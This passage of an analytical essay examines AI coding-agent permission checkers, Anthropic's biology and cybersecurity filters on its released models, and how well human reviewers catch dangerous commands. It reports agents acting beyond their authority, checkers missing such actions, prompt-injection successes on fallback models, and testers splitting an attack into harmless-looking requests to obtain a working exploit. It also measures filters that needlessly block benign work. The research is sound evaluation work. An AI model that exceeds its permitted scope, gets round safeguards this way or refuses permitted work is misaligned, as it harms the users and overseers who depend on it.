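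The vendors also focus on harm, but an agent can exceed its permission without causing harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's checker caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible. Yang and colleagues instead counted any action on the wrong target, including restarting somebody else's service. They also had Codex seek approval for state-changing commands inside its sandbox, whereas OpenAI designed the checker for actions that reach outside it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at about the same rate whether or not direct harm followed. A checker that looks only for harm will approve many of these actions. Some would annoy a colleague and others would matter little, so a miss rate for them is a weaker guide to expected damage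 than a miss rate for deleted databases.

The false-block rate also depends on the type of task. On banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, another benchmark, it was about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. All three rates are much lower than on the operations tasks, but Claude Code's is still about 30 times the rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' traffic.

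### A stronger checker

Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to a stronger checker from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. If poor judgment caused these errors, a more capable model should have reduced them.

After the upgrade to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but its false blocks on 224 authorized actions from AgentDojo rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%). A company that looked only at the miss rate would have concluded that the upgrade worked. The model had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so everything the cautious first stage flagged stayed blocked.

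Yang and colleagues then had nine models judge the same 227 actions under one procedure. Miss rates for out-of-scope actions ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

Giving the checkers more information about the targets didn't lower the miss rate either. When the checkers also received tool outputs, the overall miss rate rose from 58% to 62%, and adding each target's owner and status brought it to 59%. False blocks did fall, from 25% to 16%. Telling a checker that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also has a rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

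### Stating what the agent may do

The other intervention added one sentence to each request. For the file cleanup, the sentence permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to the login component, but it didn't list those files. Each product's checker then judged the recorded actions again.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
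|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for every product when the request stated the scope, although the fall in Codex's false blocks was just short of statistical significance. Changing the threshold could not have lowered both. With the original requests, the checkers were close to guessing, so a threshold strict enough to bring Claude Code's misses down to 8% would have blocked roughly 90% of the authorized actions, compared with 2% when the scope was stated.

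Facts about the targets became useful once the checkers knew the rules. Under the common procedure, stating the scope reduced misses to 9%, adding tool outputs reduced them to 2%, and adding current details of each target reduced them to 1%. These facts helped most with job cancellations, where a command may contain only a number. Even with the rules stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its checker, which may therefore become a greater disadvantage as users state more clearly what they permit.

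Codex's remaining errors had another cause. In one run with the scope stated, its checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorization. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because it considered the damage small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors, though some might be reasonable by Chow's rule, since a small loss justifies a higher threshold. But a user who has explicitly forbidden something probably doesn't want the checker to weigh that prohibition against convenience.

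Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. Only 13 of Claude Code's 128 original runs ended with out-of-scope changes, so most of its earlier failures probably came from not completing authorized work.

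These are best-case figures because the added sentences came from the answer key. They were complete and correct, and they contained the rules that defined an error. Yang and colleagues didn't test vague or mistaken sentences, or measure how long users would take to write good ones.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small models that check each action against 23 standing rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Beno's company sells an approval tool. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of violations but interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised detection to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 12. With only the definitions, the average false-alarm rate per rule was just 2.5%, but any of the 23 rules could interrupt an action.

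Beno's cases were artificial, and another language model wrote the examples from the same rulebook that guided the labels. The gain therefore partly reflects the benefit of telling the checker the evaluators' criteria. On 16 scenarios written later, the same model interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15.

Claude Code users can state some limits in advance. By default, Claude Code's checker trusts only the working folder and the project's own servers. Anthropic's configuration guide recommends first adding the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, because this clears the most common false blocks. Both the agent and the checker read the project's instruction file, so users can put limits such as "never force push" there. A limit mentioned only in conversation may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything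 that must never happen.

Standing instructions suit rules that rarely change, such as "delete only my own files." In Yang and colleagues' work, the permitted environment and component varied from task to task, so a user would have to state them each time or the agent would have to ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that asking the user before finishing can help an agent stay within its authority. Auto mode, however, encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions. One short question about whose files to delete could be less disruptive than several blocks, or than a deletion the owner notices a week later.

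### Showing the checker what a command does

Clear permission isn't enough if the checker can't tell what a command will do. For example, "make clean" runs the cleanup steps in a project's build file, which may delete only temporary files or the source code as well.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Caper records which files changed, what the command printed and whether it tried to reach the network. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

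The test used 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake. The checker model stayed the same, but the amount of information it received varied.

| What the checker received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
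|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Given more of the conversation, the checker prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless work, because it blocked actions more readily without getting better at telling harmful actions from their harmless twins. Predicting the actions' effects reduced harm further but left false blocks unchanged. Harm and false blocks both fell to low levels only when the checker could observe the effects.

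Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in checker with Caper. They ran both checkers with the same OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't test auto mode with Anthropic's own model. With Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The share of dangerous tasks completed safely rose from 7.8% to 40.2%, because an agent that learns which file a tool would destroy can often do the job without the tool.

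In Wu and colleagues' main tests, the trial run added about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. But the 102 tasks suit the method unusually well, because deletions and overwrites are easy to detect by comparing files before and after a command. Restoring the copy can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database. Caper therefore cuts off the network during the trial, so a command that needs a remote server may fail before its effects can be observed.

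Some checks don't require a trial run. Since the March evaluation, Anthropic has had Claude Code look for unsaved changes before any command that could discard them and pass the result to the checker. The checker can then allow a reset that destroys nothing and block the same command when it would erase unsaved work.

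## Biology and cybersecurity filters on released models

Auto mode and Caper check the actions an agent is about to take for a user. Some users of a powerful public model may intend harm, so the company that releases it also filters requests by subject. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It has since tightened one filter and loosened others, and outside testers have measured some of the effects.

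### A broad filter at launch

Anthropic's earlier biology filters were narrow. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as of May 2025. By then, Anthropic had developed constitutional classifiers. To build one, developers write rules about what to allow and what to block, generate training examples from those rules, and train a smaller model to tell the two apart. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

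By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. Its new model could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, which helps researchers design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore released the model in two forms: Mythos 5, with some filters off, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5's filters sent most biology and chemistry requests, and flagged cybersecurity requests, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

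Many of the needless blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably benign. The margin protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a filter. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the margin, and those answers are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

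### Fallback as partial abstention

Because the user still gets the weaker model's answer, the average cost of fallback per request is

share of requests that fall back × average value lost by using the weaker model.

Suppose an answer from Fable is worth $10 and one from Opus is worth $8. If the filter flags 4% of requests, sending those to Opus costs an average of 8 cents across all requests, while refusing them costs 40 cents.

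The value lost is hard to measure. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This shows how often the stronger model was better, but not by how much. If most of the differences were slight, these scientists lost little from the fallback. But one better hypothesis that led to a new drug could be worth more than all the others combined.

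The average loss can also be small while a few users lose much more. Suppose 1,000 users each have 50 sessions a month, and 20 of them are professional biologists. All of the biologists' sessions fall back to a weaker model, as do 2% of everyone else's. That makes 1,980 sessions out of 50,000, or about 4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. If each fallback removes a fifth of a session's value, the average loss is 0.8%, but the biologists lose 20%.

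Counting sessions also gives a five-minute chat the same weight as an overnight coding run, although a longer session has more chances to trigger a false positive. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the sessions most likely to fall back to another model also tend to lose the most from doing so.

CSO, a security news outlet, reported that the filter rerouted routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, by Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute. Anthropic later listed incident response among the benign uses that its filter is not meant to block, so these fallbacks were mistakes by its own standard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The founder of a company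 that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These anecdotes can't establish how common the problem was, but they come from the kinds of users whom the average describes least well.

### Answers made worse in secret

Fable 5 notified users when its biology or cybersecurity filter switched models, but Anthropic at first planned to give no notice for work on developing advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the plan from the model's system card, where Anthropic describes its safety tests. Fable itself would answer, but less effectively, because the system would modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or make small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic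 wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who were using Claude to build their own models.

It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would get a worse answer.

A hidden safeguard can reduce a model's usefulness more than an open fallback of the same quality. An engineer who gets bad advice about a training system can't tell whether the safeguard or the model's limited ability is responsible. She may spend a week acting on the advice, whereas a notice would have prompted her to ask another model. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer loses a way to find mistakes. Even users whose requests never triggered the safeguard have reason to suspect it whenever they get a poor answer.

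Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the company promised to route flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8, and that this would bring more false positives. This is probably because people who can see each block can rephrase their request until it passes, so the filter has to flag more borderline requests. Even so, an open fallback may reduce usefulness less than the secret safeguard did, despite happening more often, if users can work around it.

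### The July filter

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

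Scores on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, give an idea of how much a filter can reduce usefulness. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 65.5% for Fable 5 in June and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, each with a margin of error of about six points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% in July with the new classifier, 10.7 points lower than in June but still 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

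The filter thus removed about half of Fable's advantage over Opus on these tasks. If the advantage was the same on every task, the filter must have sent about half of the tasks to Opus. If the filter flagged the tasks where Fable was much better, far fewer fallbacks would explain the loss. Neither rate would be close to the launch average of fewer than one session in twenty. But Mercor ran its first test before the launch, so some of the difference may have other causes.

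Anthropic reported that the technique gave attackers little advantage, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The stricter filter therefore probably prevented little harm directly, relative to the amount of coding work it affected. But if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, it also helped restore users' access to the whole model.

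### Compared with what?

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad biology filter in a similar way. Misuse of biology could be catastrophic, and people with harmful aims can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". With a crude filter, people in other fields could use the model in the meantime.

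How much usefulness users lost to the filter depends on what the release is compared with. If the alternative was to wait until August 7, when Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter, the early release gave users about 40 days of access, because the launch was 59 days earlier and the suspension took up 19 of those days.

| Baseline | Software developer | Professional biologist |
|---|---|---|
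| No Fable 5 until August | Gains about 40 days of a better model | Gains and loses little |
| An unfiltered Fable 5 from June | Loses work to mistaken blocks | Loses nearly all of the better model's advantage |

The loss of usefulness should be measured against the unfiltered model, since that comparison isolates what the filter takes away. But a company that believed the model could help someone make a biological weapon could not realistically have released it unfiltered. Comparing the filtered model with no release makes almost any filter seem to have no downside, since even a model that answered only cooking questions would leave users better off than no model.

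Anthropic's argument is therefore persuasive as a reason to launch, but weaker as a defense of the filter's breadth. Judging the breadth requires comparing the filter with others that Anthropic could have had ready in June. It could perhaps have allowed basic medical questions sooner, or admitted known research institutions on the first day. At launch, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. When it released the next version on September 1, it said it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program.

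### The August revision

To make the biology filter more precise, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted outside and internal experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and answer most textbook questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

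If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic considered acceptable two months later. This is the base-rate problem again, because few people who ask about biology want to do harm.

The usefulness cost may have fallen by much less than 85%. Suppose a fallback costs the user 10 cents in value on a question about symptoms and $10 on a question about drug design. If 85 of 100 fallbacks were on symptoms and 15 were on drug design, the total cost was $158.50. By removing the 85 symptom fallbacks, the revision would have saved $8.50, or about 5%.

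It isn't entirely clear what the 85% refers to. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is accurate, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because the filter still stopped professional research. Neither source gives the share of all requests that fell back before or after the change.

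Anthropic also reduced the usefulness lost in each remaining fallback by switching to a newer fallback model. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August. A company can therefore reduce the loss of usefulness without changing the filter, provided that the better fallback model doesn't give attackers what the filter was meant to withhold.

### Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one underlying model. The company reported that the new cybersecurity filter produced 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that let users search source code for vulnerabilities, though the filter still redirected penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs. Allowing previously forbidden requests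 reduces complaints even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

A relative reduction also doesn't show how large the problem is, since a fall from 5% of requests to 2% and a fall from 0.05% to 0.02% are both 60% reductions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models also reports that the filter blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider margin because the model is more capable.

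Comparing the two versions gives an unusually direct measure of how much filtering reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult agent tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity filter intervened. Paddo, a software developer, points out that the tasks concern subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design, so the filter was stopping work it was not meant to stop.

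Paddo calls the 5.1-point gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, which leaves the gap just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Given the footnote, a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain, and the newer filter should reduce usefulness less.

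The measured cost also depends on what happens to a flagged request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's apps passed flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, while the API, which most evaluators used, returned a refusal. An evaluator could then retry with Opus or count the task as failed. If the filter flags 10 of 100 tasks, and Fable solves 65% of any group of tasks and Opus 45%, the filter lowers the score from 65% to 63% with retries, or to 58.5% if flagged tasks count as failures.

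| Treatment of the flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Left out | 65% |
| Passed to Opus | 63% |
| Counted as failures | 58.5% |

The same filter appears to lower a model's score by 0, 2 or 6.5 points, depending on how flagged tasks are scored. Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 mix the methods behind the last two figures. Anthropic scored flagged tasks as zero on a test of computer use and let an Opus model finish them on most other tests.

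The usefulness lost to a fixed filter can also grow over time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error, so a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have lost little. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so falling back to Opus 5 would now lose about 24 points. The test isn't limited to the biology that the filter blocks, but there too, each false positive loses more performance when the stronger model improves faster than its fallback.

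### Attacks on the weaker model

Fallback can also create a risk. Paddo collects the system card's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one test, the filter sent 64% of the requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from that model's responses, and none from Fable 5.1's 2,826 direct answers. In a test of agents operating a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

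These figures don't prove that the fallback caused the failures, because the filter picks out the requests that look most dangerous and the fallback model therefore received the harder ones. Paddo also acknowledges that heavy filtering is intended in tests built around cyberattacks. But Anthropic itself found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly less safely than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

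A weaker model is a safe fallback only against harms that require great skill. Opus 4.8 may be unable to design a dangerous virus, but it can follow a hidden instruction to send a company's files to an attacker. For that kind of risk, refusing or asking the user might be safer, but would reduce the agent's usefulness more than switching to a weaker model.

### Access for verified users

A pharmacologist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin. Security professionals do penetration testing and exploit development as part of their daily work, but Anthropic blocks both by default because whether the work is legitimate depends on who does it and with what authorization. A classifier that reads only the conversation mostly lacks this information.

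Verifying users lets a filter treat the same request differently depending on who makes it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public who make some request intend harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 people at approved laboratories. If the filter uses the same threshold for both groups and blocks anything with a risk above 1 in 10,000, it should block the request from the public and allow it from the laboratories. The laboratories can then do all the work that the filter would otherwise have blocked.

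Anthropic runs separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. By November, Anthropic had extended the cybersecurity program to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programs as recently expanded, but Fable 5.2 keeps strong filters for everyone outside them.

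Developers can also give customers a model's results without direct access to the model. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to search their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Customers get much of the defensive benefit but can't ask the model to write an exploit.

With verification, the remaining loss of usefulness falls on people who can't get verified. A university laboratory outside the United States, an independent security researcher or a student may have a harmless purpose but no institution to vouch for it. Applicants also lose time while they wait. Paddo mentions one web forum comment, from a person who claimed to be in the cybersecurity program and still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks, though this is only a single report. The programs also create new risks, since an attacker can steal an approved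 account or work for an approved organization.

The Context (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program as similar to Anthropic's, in that it reserves stronger capabilities for users who verify their identity. Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would make it easier to compare what gets past each company's filters, but not how much harmless work those filters block.

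### Checking after the answer

A company can also let the model answer and look for misuse afterwards. The user loses no work, and the review can reveal patterns that no single request contains. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter for Anthropic, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions its testers divided an attack into requests that were each harmless or educational, and in four of those sessions they produced a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. A stricter threshold would have to block ordinary coding help to prevent this, but a review of the whole history might catch it.

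For this purpose, Anthropic began requiring users to let it keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy, and in September Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers. The method replaces one loss of usefulness with another, since a hospital or law firm that can't allow its data to be stored may be unable to use the model at all.

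Reviewing requests after the model has answered them is a better substitute for blocking in cybersecurity than in biology. A hacker may need hundreds of requests over several days, in which case Anthropic can close the account before the attack is complete. But a single reply could contain the missing step for making a pathogen more dangerous, and closing the account then does little good because the answer can't be taken back.

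### The missing miss rates

Anthropic has published how much each loosening reduced needless blocks, but not how many more harmful requests got through. For the August biology revision, it gives no miss rate from before or after, and says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more requests through, but Anthropic also credits a better classifier. Without miss rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% reduction in needless blocks came from the moved boundary and how much from the better classifier.

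There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5.1's classifier reached the maximum score on an internal set of harmful examples and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. However, a maximum score can't reveal small changes. By the 3/n rule, a filter that catches 300 out of 300 examples could still miss 1% of similar requests, and attackers will look for requests unlike the examples.

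A filter's miss rate also covers only the traffic that reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A stricter threshold during those months would not have blocked any of the contractors' dangerous questions, though it would have blocked more harmless questions from the public.

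The missing figures matter because a very small increase in misses could outweigh a large gain in usefulness. Suppose the August revision spares users 850,000 fallbacks a month, avoiding each one is worth $1, and a successful biological attack would cost $10 billion. The revision is worthwhile only if it raises the monthly chance of such an attack by less than about 1 in 12,000. No test can measure a change that small directly. But Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both miss rates.

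## How well human reviewers catch dangerous actions

If a reviewer approves an action that the filter correctly flagged, the company suffers the harm and also loses the time spent on the review. In recent experiments with approval prompts, the share of unacceptable requests that people approved ranged from about 24% to 86%.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published a test of human reviewers in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

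Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Deferring to users is more worrying, because testers would have let 85% of the blocked commands run if each block had been an ordinary approval prompt. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. A prompt that explained the classifier's objection would probably get more attention, but the test used ordinary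 prompts.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

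The test setting probably understated how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers had no files, customers or jobs at risk, and some may have assumed that commands in a test environment could do no real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Because the sample is large, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how well the setting resembles real work.

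The test also left out cases where a person has an advantage. In the independent tests of permission checkers, most of the dangerous actions that the checkers missed broke a rule that the request never mentioned, such as whose files the agent could delete. Users often know such rules for their own projects, but a tester working in someone else's project doesn't.

Anthropic sells the product and published the result to justify changing the default. In its announcement, it doesn't list the commands or report how often testers and auto mode stopped harmless ones in the same sessions. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but he points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

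### What users do in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but it is weak evidence of that because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Users' settings show that many avoid reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a system shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions.

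Some prompts also give users little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it examines. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

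So without an automatic checker, many users would have no check at all. To compare manual and auto mode in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

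These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose it flags auto-mode sessions more readily, perhaps because a blocked command triggers a flag even though nothing happened. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 24 | 24 |
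| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here the modes are equally safe, yet the percentages match Anthropic's. Users also choose their mode, and if many turn auto mode off for sensitive work, as some engineers do, manual sessions will contain more chances for serious harm. But auto-mode sessions may be longer, giving the agent more time to do damage, which could bias the comparison the other way. Harm rates across all sessions, ideally for the same users before and after they switched, would be much better evidence.

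### Asking less often about larger decisions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because a user may just want a different approach. But people evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them. Reviewing 60 commands for five seconds each takes five minutes, which may be better spent on one plan and the two or three commands that can't be undone.

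Plans have their own weaknesses. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Some developers also treat the plan as a substitute for the work and check the code less. A plan doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. The cleanup of test copies that deleted thousands of a developer's original files would have looked sensible as a plan. A plan also can't show hostile instructions that the agent reads after the user approves it, so the company still needs a check on actions that depart from the plan.

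Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten. A third group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or require approval for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

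| | Approve each action | Model selects what to ask | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second group had close to ideal conditions for deferral. The model sent them all seven excess actions and only three others, so they should have refused most of the prompts they saw, yet they still approved 46% of the excess actions. A filter can therefore defer the right actions without making reviewers more likely to refuse them.

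Standing rules did worse because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Perhaps requests seemed already vetted because they had passed through the participants' own rules, but the experiment can't establish the reason. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment.

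Participants had never authorized the excess actions, but they may have welcomed some of them. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling. This group also refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions, had no coding work to finish and made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds.

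### Radiologists and risk scores

Medicine has tested ways of rationing expert attention for much longer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The workload and detection counts below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

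| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

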